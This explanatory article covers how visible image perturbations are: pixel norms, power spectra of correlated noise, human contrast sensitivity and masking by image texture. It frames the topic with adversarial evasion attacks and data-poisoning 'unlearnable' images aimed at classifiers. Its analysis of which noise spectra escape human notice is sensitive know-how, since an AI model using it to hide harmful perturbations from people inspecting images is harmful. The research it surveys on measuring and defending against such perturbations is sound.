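# Why correlated, texture-like image perturbations can be harder to see than white noise, and how visibility is measured

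## Perturbations, white noise and correlated noise

An image perturbation is a pattern of small changes that someone adds to the pixels of a digital picture. In computer security, the aim is usually to make an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign") go wrong without people noticing the changes. If x is the clean picture, as a list of pixel values, and δ is the perturbation, then the altered picture is x′ = x + δ. Whether anyone sees δ depends partly on how large its values are and partly on how they are arranged. The same amount of change can look like television static, soft clouds or a fine weave. The usual limits on perturbations restrict only the amount of change, not its arrangement.

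Such a pattern can interfere with a classifier's training or with its later predictions. An adversarial perturbation is added to an image before a trained classifier processes it, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an evasion attack. A poisoning perturbation is added to training images, and this is called availability poisoning when the aim is to make the whole model perform badly rather than to plant one chosen error. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a typical case in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, in which the owner of an image collection perturbs every image but leaves the labels correct, to spoil the collection for anyone who trains on it without permission. A model trained on this "unlearnable" data does well on the perturbed images and badly on clean ones.

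### Who looks at the picture

A photographer who protects a portfolio this way can compare each altered file with its original, but visitors to the website and engineers who scrape it see only the altered files. The engineers may not look at them at all, since scraped collections are too large for anyone to review in a meaningful way, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that owners use against face recognition, unauthorised training and imitation by image generators. In all of them, the owner adds the signal before release and keeps it small so that the picture retains its value for human viewers. Those viewers therefore matter more than the scraper when an owner decides how visible the signal can be.

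In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined realistic attack scenarios and found no compelling real case in which the attacker strictly needed a change that nobody could tell from the original. People watching an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match will put up with odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Guards at an entrance with a face-recognition camera do not know every banned person by sight, so they watch for anyone who looks suspicious. A fainter change still helps an attacker, who can deny it more easily and may be able to use it for longer before being caught. Gilmer and colleagues looked at attacks on models that had already been trained, so their finding does not settle the question for the photographer, who has a clear reason to want the picture to look unchanged.

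### The size of a perturbation

A colour picture h pixels high and w pixels wide contains n = 3hw values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), four numbers commonly describe the size of δ:

- l2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- l-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)
- root-mean-square (RMS) size: RMS = ‖δ‖₂ / √n
- peak signal-to-noise ratio: PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / RMS²), in decibels

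The l2 norm measures the total change across the whole image, while the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. RMS is the typical size of the change per value. PSNR expresses RMS on a logarithmic scale, where a higher number means a smaller change. Its formula uses the square of the maximum pixel value, which is 1 for pixel values from 0 to 1 and 255² for values from 0 to 255. A norm budget, written ε, is the largest norm a perturbation is allowed to have.

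Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, loosely describe the l2 distance as "root-mean-square". The l2 distance is actually √n times the RMS, where n is the number of values in the picture, and this factor matters when pictures differ in size. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use ε = 1 in the l2 norm for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and ε = 3 for pictures of 96 × 96. The larger pictures have nine times as many values, so √n is three times as large and the RMS size is the same for both. It is 0.018, or about 4.6 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file, which gives a PSNR of 34.9 decibels.

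The l-infinity norm is less closely related to the total. Under a common limit of 8/255, a pattern that changes every value of a 32 × 32 picture by the full amount has an l2 norm of 1.74 and a PSNR of 30.1 decibels, while one that changes a single value by that amount has an l2 norm of only 0.03. Similarly, a pattern with an l2 norm of 1 can move one value from black to full brightness, or all 3,072 values by 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps.

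When pixel changes are very small, their arrangement hardly affects visibility. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one step in 255, which they consider impossible to see. For larger changes, measures of size alone do not establish whether a perturbation is visible. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) uses a budget of 4 steps instead of the customary 8, because perturbations at 8 were visible. Papers still often cite PSNR to support claims of invisibility. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), for example, reports it for several unlearnable-data methods and describes all but one as having "strong imperceptibility".

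If δ looks like a smooth cloud, randomly shuffling its values across the picture makes it look like static. All four numbers stay the same because they depend only on the values, not on their positions. Describing how the values are arranged requires other tools.

### White noise, autocorrelation and the power spectrum

In white noise, each pixel's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, here a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean zero, so it can't be predicted from its neighbours. White noise is a natural baseline for comparing visibility, but it works poorly as a poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that when fresh random noise was added to every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the result still reached about 90% accuracy on clean pictures. Poisoners use structured patterns because networks learn them easily,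 and any reduction in visibility is a by-product.

Correlated noise is noise in which neighbouring values depend on each other statistically. Autocorrelation measures this dependence. For a row of pixels x₁, x₂, x₃, … with mean zero and the same statistics everywhere, the autocorrelation ρₖ is the average product of two values k pixels apart, divided by the variance (the average square of one value). It is 1 at distance zero, and for white noise it is 0 at every other distance.

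The power spectrum carries the same information in another form. It treats the row as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each, from slow drifts across the row to the fastest possible alternation. With frequency ω in cycles per pixel, Gu (2024), in *Stationary Stochastic Processes*, gives it as

f(ω) = 1 + 2(ρ₁ cos 2πω + ρ₂ cos 4πω + ρ₃ cos 6πω + …)

The highest frequency is ω = ½, where the pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. For white noise, every ρ in the bracket is zero, so f(ω) = 1 at every frequency, and coarse and fine detail have equal shares of the energy. With this scaling, the average of f over all frequencies is always 1, whatever the correlations, so for a given variance, correlation moves energy between frequencies without changing the total.

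The simplest correlated noise shows how far this can go. Let each value be a fixed multiple φ of the one before, plus a fresh independent random term aₜ:

xₜ = φ·xₜ₋₁ + aₜ, with φ between −1 and 1

If the random terms have variance s², the variance v of the row must satisfy v = φ²v + s², which gives v = s²/(1 − φ²). To get the autocorrelation, multiply both sides by the value k pixels back and take the average. The fresh term is independent of everything earlier and drops out, leaving ρₖ = φ·ρₖ₋₁. Since ρ₀ is 1, it follows that ρₖ = φᵏ. Summing the series for the spectrum gives

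f(ω) = (1 − φ²) / (1 − 2φ cos 2πω + φ²)

When φ = 0.9, the formula gives (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 19 at the lowest frequency, where the cosine is 1, and 1/19 at the highest, where the cosine is −1. The slowest waves therefore have 19 × 19 = 361 times the power of the fastest. When φ = −0.9, the fastest waves instead have 361 times the power of the slowest.

| | φ = 0.9 | White noise | φ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
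| Correlation with the next pixel | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Correlation two pixels away | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Power at the lowest frequency | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Power at the highest frequency | 0.05 | 1 | 19 |
| RMS step between neighbours* | 0.45 | 1.41 | 1.95 |
| RMS of the average over 100 pixels* | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

*As a multiple of the pattern's own RMS size.

With φ = 0.9, the row drifts gently up and down. With φ = −0.9, it changes sign at nearly every pixel, more often than white noise does, so its light and dark values almost cancel when an observer or a lens blurs a stretch of pixels together. The correlation is equally strong in both cases. Reversing the sign of every second value in a row with φ = 0.9 produces a row that follows the same rule with φ = −0.9, because the Gaussian random term has the same distribution when its sign is reversed. Only the signs change, so both rows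 have exactly the same l2 norm, l-infinity norm, RMS and PSNR.

Correlated noise can be smooth or rough, so a claim that it is harder to see than white noise is incomplete without the spectrum. In an image, the correlation can also differ between directions. Noise with a correlation of 0.9 between neighboring pixels along the rows and −0.9 down the columns forms thin horizontal stripes, while noise with −0.9 in both directions forms a fine checkerboard.

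### What "imperceptible" can mean

"Harder to see" is also imprecise. The literature uses "imperceptible" in at least three senses: an observer cannot detect a difference between the altered picture and the original, an observer who has never seen the original would not suspect that someone had altered it, or an observer still names the same object.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish three limits on what an attacker may do. The attacker may be restricted to an "indistinguishable" perturbation, a "content-preserving" change or a "non-suspicious" input. The first is the strictest, because if nobody can tell the altered picture from the original, nobody will find it more suspicious or see a different object in it. A picture can meet either of the other two conditions and still be distinguishable from the original. If a background wall changes from cream to pale green, the difference is obvious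 beside the original but unremarkable without it. Heavy static over a photograph of a dog arouses suspicion at once, but everybody still sees a dog.

Much of the literature switches between different criteria for imperceptibility. NIST illustrates an evasion attack with a change too small for people to observe, but two pages later explains "imperceptible" as meaning that people still recognise the picture correctly, which is a far easier requirement to meet. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires perturbed data to be indistinguishable from the original to human observers, but implements this as a limit on the perturbation's norm, which involves no observer.

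*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful definition, which covers attacks that ignore pixel norms, such as recolouring. It sets one condition on the label people give a picture and another on whether they think the picture was modified. For the second, the average rating of altered pictures must stay within a set tolerance of the average for untouched ones. This comparison is necessary because people also suspect genuine photographs, particularly old ones with poor lighting and low resolution.

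In the study in *IAP* (2025), 28 people saw each altered picture next to its clean version, which tests detection. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested suspicion by having people label single pictures "perturbed" or "clean", and they flagged 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 steps. Rates from the two designs can't be compared directly. Detection is the relevant test for the photographer, who has the original at hand, and suspicion is the relevant one for her visitors and the scraper.

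### The puzzle

Structured noise is often said to be less visible than white noise of the same size. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say something similar about their autoregressive perturbations, in which each pixel is a weighted sum of nearby pixels already generated. They write that the patterns are less perceptible once the initial strip of Gaussian noise is removed, but they did not measure this. In their close-up of a horse, a careful viewer can see a checkered blue pattern in the background.

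A perturbation's structure and its visibility seem to be related. In a survey for *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), people rated pictures from several attacks, all with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps. Pictures from SimBA-DCT, which builds its perturbation from cosine waves, scored much like untouched photographs. More than half of the participants called the results of two other attacks "very much visible": SimBA, which alters individual pixels, and the Square Attack, which adds square patches. The difference is large, but the survey does not isolate the effect of structure. An l-infinity budget limits the largest change to any pixel but not the total change, so the attacks may also have differed in energy.

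A fair comparison would hold the energy fixed and vary the spectrum, but the result may still differ between pictures. Grain that stands out against a clear sky may be invisible against gravel. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people see a change depends on how long they have and how much they want to find it. Visibility also depends on viewing distance and picture size. Enlarging a picture tenfold at the same viewing distance makes the perturbation appear ten times as coarse, so a checked pattern that was too fine to see can become obvious without any change to δ.

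## How the eye's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail weights noise

People see medium-scale patterns more easily than coarser or finer ones of the same contrast. The contrast sensitivity function is a curve that describes this by showing how faint a pattern can be at each spatial frequency and still be seen. Combining the curve with a perturbation's power spectrum gives a first estimate of how visible the perturbation is.

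### Measuring contrast sensitivity

An experimenter shows an observer a grating, a patch of soft light and dark stripes on a plain background, and varies its contrast to find the lowest level the observer can reliably detect. Contrast is how far the stripes depart from the background's brightness, as a fraction of that brightness. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of this threshold contrast, so a sensitivity of 400 means that the observer can just see a contrast of 0.25%. Repeating the test with wider and narrower stripes gives the sensitivity curve. Its horizontal axis is in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of visual angle, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

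The curve also depends on brightness, colour, flicker, the size of the patch and its distance from the point of gaze. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits one model to 18 sets of measurements that cover all of these. The model's error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in sensitivity, and observers differ from one another by about as much. Anyone can calculate the curve for a given screen from the parameters in the *castleCSF fitting report*.

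A much simpler formula comes from Ahumada and Watson, in *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*. With f in cycles per degree, it is

S(f) = e^(−f/7.4) − 0.85·e^(−(f/1.9)²)

The first term falls steadily as detail gets finer, and the second lowers sensitivity to coarse detail. The formula leaves out colour and brightness, but with a few corrections it predicts average thresholds for the ModelFest patterns to within one decibel. ModelFest is a public data set of thresholds for 43 grey patterns from each of 16 observers (Watson and Ahumada, 2005, *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*).

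The table gives sensitivity as a percentage of each curve's peak. The castleCSF columns are for a still grey pattern on a background of 100 candelas per square metre, about as bright as a monitor.

| Cycles per degree | Pixels per cycle* | castleCSF, 1 square degree | castleCSF, 100 square degrees | Ahumada and Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 19% | 43% | 24% |
| 1 | 30 | 38% | 73% | 38% |
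| 2 | 15 | 78% | 100% | 81% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 100% | 76% | 96% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 73% | 35% | 57% |
| 15 | 2 | 32% | 12% | 22% |

*On a screen with 30 pixels per degree.

The large patch is easier to see at every frequency, with a peak sensitivity of 414 compared with 134 for the small one. Sensitivity to the large patch also peaks at coarser detail, near 2 cycles per degree instead of 4, because the eye adds up coarse stripes over a wider area than fine ones. Patch size is one reason published peaks differ. *Contrast sensitivity reveals an oculomotor strategy for temporally encoding space* (Casile, Victor and Rucci, 2019) puts the typical peak at 3 to 5 cycles per degree.

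### Why sensitivity falls at both ends

Sensitivity to fine detail falls mainly because the eye blurs the image. Light scatters inside the eye, the lens focuses imperfectly and the pupil diffracts the light passing through it. The spacing of the light-sensitive cones in the retina sets a further limit. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured where detail disappears altogether by moving a display on rails towards and away from 18 observers. On average, they could make out high-contrast black-and-white patterns up to 94 pixels per degree, which is 47 cycles per degree.

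Researchers disagree about why the eye is less sensitive to coarse detail. The usual explanation is lateral inhibition. Light on the centre of the small region that a retinal cell responds to excites the cell, while light on the surrounding ring suppresses it. A broad stripe covers both, so the two effects largely cancel. Casile and colleagues argue that this cancellation is too weak to explain the loss of sensitivity. To match the behaviour of macaques, whose contrast sensitivity closely resembles ours, the suppression from the ring would have to be more than twice as strong as physiologists have measured.

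Casile and colleagues offer an alternative explanation for the fall in sensitivity at low frequencies, based on eye movements. Even when people stare at a point, their eyes drift slightly. This sweeps fine stripes across each retinal cell and makes its input flicker, but hardly changes the input from broad stripes. When Casile and colleagues fed recorded eye movements into model cells, the cells reproduced the fall in sensitivity. Without the drift, the fall disappeared.

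For a still picture, both explanations lead to the same curve. The fall in sensitivity to coarse detail also disappears when the pattern flickers several times a second, so coarse noise that changes from one video frame to the next is easier to see than it would be in a photograph.

### From pixels to cycles per degree

A perturbation's power spectrum is in cycles per pixel, so comparing it with the curve requires a viewing distance. One degree of visual angle covers about 0.0175 times the distance to the screen. With d for the distance and p for the width of a pixel,

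pixels per degree = 0.0175·d / p

A monitor with pixels 0.25 millimetres wide has 30 pixels per degree of visual angle when viewed from 43 centimetres away. One light-dark cycle takes at least two pixels, so the finest horizontal or vertical pattern it can show has 15 cycles per degree. A checkerboard of single pixels has about 21 cycles per degree along the diagonal.

Moving back to 86 centimetres doubles these figures, and a sharper screen has a similar effect. Ashraf and colleagues give 65 pixels per degree for a recent tablet viewed from 35 centimetres. The finest stripes it can show have about 32 cycles per degree, where Ahumada and Watson's formula gives a tenth of the sensitivity it gives at 15 cycles per degree. The same file can therefore look grainy on a monitor and clean on a tablet, even though its pixel norm is the same.

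### Visible noise energy

Watson and Ahumada's *Blur Clarified* presents a model of how people tell two patterns apart. The model filters the difference between the patterns by the contrast sensitivity function, then squares and sums the result to get the visible energy. It predicts that observers notice the difference when this energy reaches a fixed level. The model accounts for the main results of eight earlier studies of how well people detect blur in an edge, without any special mechanism for blur.

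For an image perturbation, the difference is δ itself. Filtering multiplies the strength of each wave by S, so it multiplies the wave's power by S². If N(u, v) is the perturbation's power at horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, then its visible energy is

V = Σ N(u, v) · S(u, v)²

with the sum running over all frequencies in the picture. The pixel norm fixes the sum of N alone. Moving an amount of power P from frequency f₁ to frequency f₂ leaves the norm unchanged and alters the visible energy by

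ΔV = P · [S(f₂)² − S(f₁)²]

Visibility therefore falls only if the eye is less sensitive at the new frequency than at the old one, whether the new one is coarser or finer.

This calculation assumes a plain background. Texture in the picture raises the threshold through masking, and perturbations of the usual size need this masking to stay hidden. Suppose alternate columns of a mid-grey picture are 4.6 brightness steps lighter and darker than the average, which matches the RMS size of the autoregressive poisons. A screen's light output rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so the stripes have a contrast of about 8%. For a large picture at 15 cycles per degree, castleCSF gives a sensitivity of 50, or a threshold of 2%. On a plain background, even the finest stripes the monitor can show would therefore be at four times the threshold.

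### What local averaging does

Averaging over small squares roughly approximates the blur in the eye, and it shows why smoothing noise can make it easier to see. If white noise has an RMS size of 4.6 steps, averaging each square of 4 × 4 pixels combines 16 independent values and reduces the RMS size to 4.6/√16 = 1.15 steps. If the noise instead has one random value for each square, also with an RMS size of 4.6, averaging doesn't change it. The two patterns start with the same norm and PSNR, but after averaging, the blocky one has four times the RMS size and 16 times the power.

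The real difference in visibility is smaller, because the eye does not average everything within a square and its sensitivity also falls for very coarse detail. At 30 pixels per degree, the formula for V gives the blocky noise about three times the visible energy of white noise with Ahumada and Watson's curve, and about five times with castleCSF for a picture ten degrees across. Visible energy is proportional to the square of RMS size, so the blocky noise should reach threshold at roughly half the RMS size of the white noise.

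Image Engineering's *Noise*, a technical note from a German camera-testing laboratory, shows a noise pattern at its original grain size and enlarged two and four times. All three versions have a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 64, and hence the same signal-to-noise ratio. From close up, the version with the largest grain looks the noisiest, while from far away all three look uniform. The note doesn't report a number of observers, but readers can repeat the demonstration on their own screens.

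The laboratory had noticed that pictures from cameras with similar signal-to-noise ratios did not look equally noisy, so it turned to a measure called visual noise, which, unlike PSNR, weights the noise spectrum by the eye's sensitivity at an assumed viewing distance. Visual noise has been a normative part of the international standard for camera noise since 2013, including in the current edition, ISO's *Photography — Electronic still-picture imaging — Noise measurements* (2023).

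### When coarser noise is harder to see

White noise spreads its power evenly over all the frequencies the pixel grid can carry, so its visible energy is its total power times the average of S² over those frequencies. A pattern with nearly all its power at one frequency is less visible than white noise with the same total power if S² at that frequency is below this average.

At 30 pixels per degree, Ahumada and Watson's curve is above this average between 1.2 and 9.5 cycles per degree. For a picture ten degrees across, castleCSF is above it between 0.4 and 8.2 cycles per degree. Noise within these ranges should be easier to see than white noise, and noise outside them harder. The two curves give similar limits for fine noise, which should be harder to see than white noise when its cycles are shorter than three or four pixels. For coarse noise, the cycles must be longer than 25 pixels according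 to Ahumada and Watson's curve, but longer than about 80 according to castleCSF.

Gradually smoothing white noise should therefore make it more visible at first and then less visible. We can check this with the simple autoregressive row, in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a fresh random term. Repeating one such row down a picture produces irregular vertical stripes. The table compares their visible energy with that of stripes made from white noise of the same RMS size, at 30 pixels per degree.

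| Sensitivity curve | φ = −0.9 | White noise | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahumada and Watson | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| castleCSF, 100 square degrees | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Both curves predict that the rapidly alternating row (φ = −0.9) is much harder to see than white noise and that the mildly smooth row (φ = 0.5) is easier. Their predictions differ for the very smooth row (φ = 0.9), which has half its power below 0.5 cycles per degree. Ahumada and Watson's curve comes from small test patterns, in which broad stripes are hard to see, so it probably overestimates how hard smooth noise is to see in a large picture.

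These predictions come from gratings. Experiments that measured thresholds for filtered noise, described later, test them more directly. Dim light and looking away from the pattern both reduce sensitivity to fine detail more than to coarse detail. Ashraf and colleagues found that the resolution limit for black-and-white patterns ten degrees from the point of gaze was less than half its central value. Fine grain at the edge of a large picture can therefore be invisible until the viewer looks straight at it.

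### Enlarging a small picture

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels and only 8 millimetres wide on the monitor described above, so people inspecting it will usually enlarge it. At ten times the width, it has 3 image pixels per degree, and its finest horizontal pattern drops from 15 to 1.5 cycles per degree.

The perturbation's whole spectrum now lies where sensitivity mostly rises with frequency, so moving power to coarser scales makes the perturbation harder to see rather than easier. Alternating columns, the best hidden pattern at the original size, become one of the most conspicuous. In castleCSF, sensitivity to them rises from about 43 to about 390, partly because they are coarser and partly because the picture covers a hundred times the area.

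This assumes smooth enlargement, which interpolates between the original pixels. Pixel replication turns each pixel into a block of 10 × 10 identical ones, whose sharp edges add fine detail. Alternating columns become a square wave, which combines the basic wave at 1.5 cycles per degree with weaker ones at 4.5, 7.5 and so on. The wave at 4.5 has a third of the basic wave's amplitude, but it lies near the peak of the eye's sensitivity. With Ahumada and Watson's formula, these extra waves add about 30% to the visible energy of the basic wave. The edges matter more for a smooth perturbation, because they turn gradual changes that the eye is largely insensitive to into abrupt steps.

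Image-viewing software may use either method, so a claim about how visible a perturbation is in a small picture should specify the method, the displayed size and the viewing distance.

### Colour noise

In Ashraf and colleagues' model, sensitivity to patterns that change hue but not brightness falls towards fine detail but levels off at the coarse end, where sensitivity to brightness patterns falls again. The difference arises because lateral inhibition is much weaker in the colour pathways. By the formula for ΔV, making pure colour noise coarser never makes it less visible, whatever the viewing distance, although patch size complicates this for very broad blotches. Very smooth noise can therefore be harder to see when it varies in brightness than when it varies in colour.

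As detail gets finer, sensitivity to colour falls faster for some pairs of colours than for others. In *Visual Noise Revision for ISO 15739*, Wueller, Matsui and Katoh propose sensitivity curves that, at 8 cycles per degree, keep 78% of their peak for brightness, 66% for red-green and 4% for blue-yellow. They also had 31 people adjust grey noise until it looked as strong as various kinds of coloured noise. The resulting formula filters the noise by these curves, then counts red-green noise 0.18 times as much as brightness noise of the same standard deviation, and blue-yellow noise 0.15 times as much.

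Other measurements fit this only in part. Observers in the sliding-display experiment could resolve red-green patterns up to 89 pixels per degree, almost as fine as black and white, but yellow-violet patterns only up to 53. Ashraf and colleagues did not adjust the colours to each person's eyes, so some observers may have seen small differences in brightness. *Determining Visibility Thresholds for Spatial and Spatiotemporal Chromatic Noise* (2019) tested noise instead of gratings and found that sensitivity fell quickly at high frequencies, with no significant difference between red-green and blue-yellow.

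A perturbation with independent values in the red, green and blue channels contains both brightness noise and colour noise. At fine scales, its visibility comes mostly from the changes in brightness. As the noise gets coarser, the changes in colour contribute more.

### Blue noise in printing

Dithering, which simple black-and-white printers use to imitate grey, also involves arranging a fixed amount of error. The printer can only place a dot of ink or leave the paper white, so it scatters dots. If a share g of the positions is black, the variance of the pattern is g(1 − g), wherever the dots go. For a medium grey, with g = ½, the RMS error is half the range from black to white, or about 28 times the size of the poison perturbations above, yet a good print looks like smooth grey.

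Scattering the dots independently produces white noise, with chance clusters and gaps that readers see as blotches. A regular grid avoids these but can create visible lines and interfere with patterns in the picture. In "blue" noise, the dots are placed irregularly but kept apart, so there are few clusters or gaps and little power at low frequencies. It is named after blue light, which is at the high-frequency end of the visible spectrum.

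The method works because printed dots are small enough. At 600 dots per inch and a reading distance of 40 centimetres, there are about 165 dots per degree, so the pattern can carry up to 82 cycles per degree. The average observer can see only up to 47, so the method can place much of the error above that limit, where even a large error is invisible without a magnifying glass.

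## How image texture hides noise that resembles it

The contrast sensitivity function applies to patterns on a plain background. In a photograph, the image content usually raises the contrast people need to see a perturbation on top of it, an effect called masking. Without masking, even the finest stripes in the earlier monitor example were at four times their threshold contrast. Masking tends to be strongest where the image and the perturbation have similar frequencies and orientations, which is the best reason to expect texture-like noise to be hard to see in textured areas.

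### How the picture weakens the response

Each cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process images, responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation in a small region of the scene. Models represent groups of similar cells as filters. For example, a filter for fine vertical detail responds strongly to a picket fence but hardly at all to a horizon.

If someone adds faint vertical stripes to a photograph of the fence, the same filter receives the fence and the stripes together. It is already active, so the stripes can only show up as a change in its response. That change is small because active filters suppress one another. Models describe this as divisive normalisation: they divide each filter's input by the pooled activity of nearby filters with similar tuning, itself included. Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026), in *The spatial area of the normalization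 pool in early visual processing*, use the form

R = D^(p+q) / (β^p + Σ wₖ·Dₖ^p)

R is the filter's response, leaving out a constant factor. D is its drive, which is the contrast it picks up multiplied by the eye's sensitivity. The sum adds the drives Dₖ of the filters in the pool, each weighted by wₖ, and β is a constant that matters only when those drives are small. Hassan and colleagues estimated from their measurements that p is about 2 and q is about 0.58.

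If q is rounded to 0.5, β is 1 and the filter is alone in its pool, the formula becomes R = D^2.5 / (1 + D²). Suppose a viewer notices any rise in R of at least 0.5. On a plain grey background, a drive of 1 gives R = 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If the picture already supplies a drive of 10, R is 316/101 = 3.13. To be noticed, an addition must raise R to 3.63, which takes a total drive of 13.3, so the threshold rises to 3.3. An addition of 1, just visible on plain grey, would raise R by only 0.16.

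Texture at right angles to the added stripes doesn't excite the filter that detects them, but it can still reduce that filter's response through the pool. With an illustrative pool weight of 0.05, this texture raises the threshold much less than texture parallel to the stripes does.

| Texture under the added stripes | Drive from the texture | Threshold for the stripes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 |
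| Same frequency and orientation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Same frequency and orientation | 10 | 3.3 |
| Same frequency and orientation | 20 | 4.7 |
| Same frequency, at right angles | 10* | 1.9 |

*In the filters tuned to the texture.

The second row is correct. A very faint matching pattern makes the addition easier to see, because the response at first rises faster than the drive. *Contrast Gain Control in Plaid Pattern Detection* describes this dip in thresholds as one of the facts a theory of pattern vision must explain. A texture therefore hides a perturbation that resembles it only when the texture is well above its own threshold.

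In this model, a picture would need matching stripes at about 14 times threshold to hide the stripes at four times their threshold. At the finest frequency on the monitor, 14 times threshold is a contrast of nearly 30%, and photographs have little contrast in such fine detail.

Two studies provide direct evidence that the suppression depends on orientation. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* found this dependence in recordings from single cells. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1*, trained two macaques to report a small horizontal grating on a larger striped background, and measured V1 activity with a voltage-sensitive dye during the task. The monkeys did worst when the background stripes were also horizontal. For roughly the first tenth of a second, the target added most to the V1 response when the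 background matched it, the opposite of what the monkeys' performance would suggest. After that, it added least when the background matched. A model in which the division starts after a short delay broadly reproduces both phases.

Suppression also acts only over short distances. Hassan and colleagues showed seven people a small grating on top of a matching one and varied the size of the lower one. Away from the centre of gaze, thresholds for detecting the small grating rose as the lower one grew, then levelled off. The results fit suppression pooled over an area with a standard deviation of 0.65 cycles. For stripes at 4 cycles per degree, that is 0.16 degrees, or about five pixels on a monitor with 30 pixels per degree, so hair does almost nothing to hide fine noise on a cheek a degree away. At the centre of gaze, the lower grating raised thresholds whatever its size, and they could not explain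 why.

### Unfamiliar backgrounds

Division by pooled activity explains what vision scientists call contrast masking. Noise masking instead occurs when the background varies unpredictably. The filter's response to the background then varies too, so the viewer cannot tell whether a strong response comes from an added perturbation or from the background alone.

*Image quality and entropy masking* (Watson, Borthwick and Taylor, 1997) reports that these two effects do not account for all masking. On each trial, three observers saw the same type of background twice and chose the presentation that also contained a small grating of 4 cycles per degree. The backgrounds were a matching grating, a photograph, white noise, and noise limited to frequencies around that of the target. All except the white noise had the same contrast energy, so those three should have produced about the same contrast masking.

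| Background | Average threshold, relative to plain grey |
|---|---|
| Matching grating | 1.4 |
| Photograph, always the same one | 1.4 |
| Band-limited noise, always the same sample | 2.6 |
| Band-limited noise, new sample on each trial | 5.5 |
| Band-limited noise, new sample at each presentation | 4.7 |
| White noise*, always the same sample | 3.5 |
| White noise*, new sample at each presentation | 2.8 |

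*With eight times the contrast energy of the other backgrounds.

Band-limited noise hid the target far better than a grating of equal energy, so contrast masking cannot be the whole explanation. Noise masking cannot be the whole explanation either. Thresholds were no lower when both presentations in a trial used the same noise sample, even though an observer could in principle have cancelled out the noise by comparing the two.

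At first, the photograph hid the target about as well as constantly changing noise, but with practice, thresholds fell almost to the level for the grating within a few blocks of 32 trials. The fixed band-limited noise took longer to learn, and observers showed no sign of learning the white noise in seven blocks. Watson and colleagues call this third effect "entropy masking" because it depends on how much the viewer does not know about the background. The experiment used only three observers and one photograph, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in other pictures.

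The photographer with the protected portfolio knows her pictures, so they mask the noise less for her than for a first-time visitor.

The table also shows that noise can mask a grating better when it resembles the grating. When the noise sample changed at each presentation, band-limited noise masked the grating more than white noise did, even though the white noise had eight times the energy. This is probably because much of the white noise's energy was at frequencies that the grating did not contain. When the sample stayed the same, white noise masked the grating more, because observers learned the band-limited noise but not the white noise.

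How well a background hides noise depends on its regularity as well as its familiarity. In *Self-similarity based structural regularity for just noticeable difference estimation*, Wu, Qi and Shi (2012) added the same white noise to four patterns, each made of the same number of black and white pixels. The noise is easy to see on the regular patterns and hard to see on the irregular ones. They argue that viewers can predict a regular pattern from its surroundings, so a deviation stands out. They apply the same argument to edges, which have high contrast but hide little noise. Gravel should therefore hide noise better than a brick wall of equal contrast. Their evidence is mainly a set of demonstration pictures, but it fits the learning results, in which simpler backgrounds lost their masking effect sooner.

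### Thresholds in natural scenes

Real scenes vary in many ways at once. In *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017) separated the effects of these variations by cutting 1,204 greyscale photographs into millions of patches 0.8 degrees wide. They sorted the patches by average luminance, contrast and similarity to the target, with ten levels of each. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing how the patch and the target divide their contrast among frequencies and orientations, regardless of where the light and dark parts fall.

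The targets were a grating and a plaid, both of 4 cycles per degree. On each trial, one of three observers saw a patch with its surroundings for a quarter of a second and reported whether the patch contained the target. The target was present on half the trials. No patch appeared twice. The threshold was the target strength at which 69% of answers were correct.

Thresholds rose roughly in a straight line with each of the three properties. A single formula for both targets predicted the pattern closely:

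threshold ∝ L · (C − 0.015) · (S − 0.071)

L is luminance as a share of the maximum in the photograph, C is contrast and S is similarity. Under the formula, over the range tested with the grating, the threshold rises sixfold as contrast goes from 0.06 to 0.29 but only doubles as similarity goes from 0.25 to 0.43. A high-contrast texture that moderately resembles the perturbation can therefore hide more of it than a low-contrast texture that resembles it closely.

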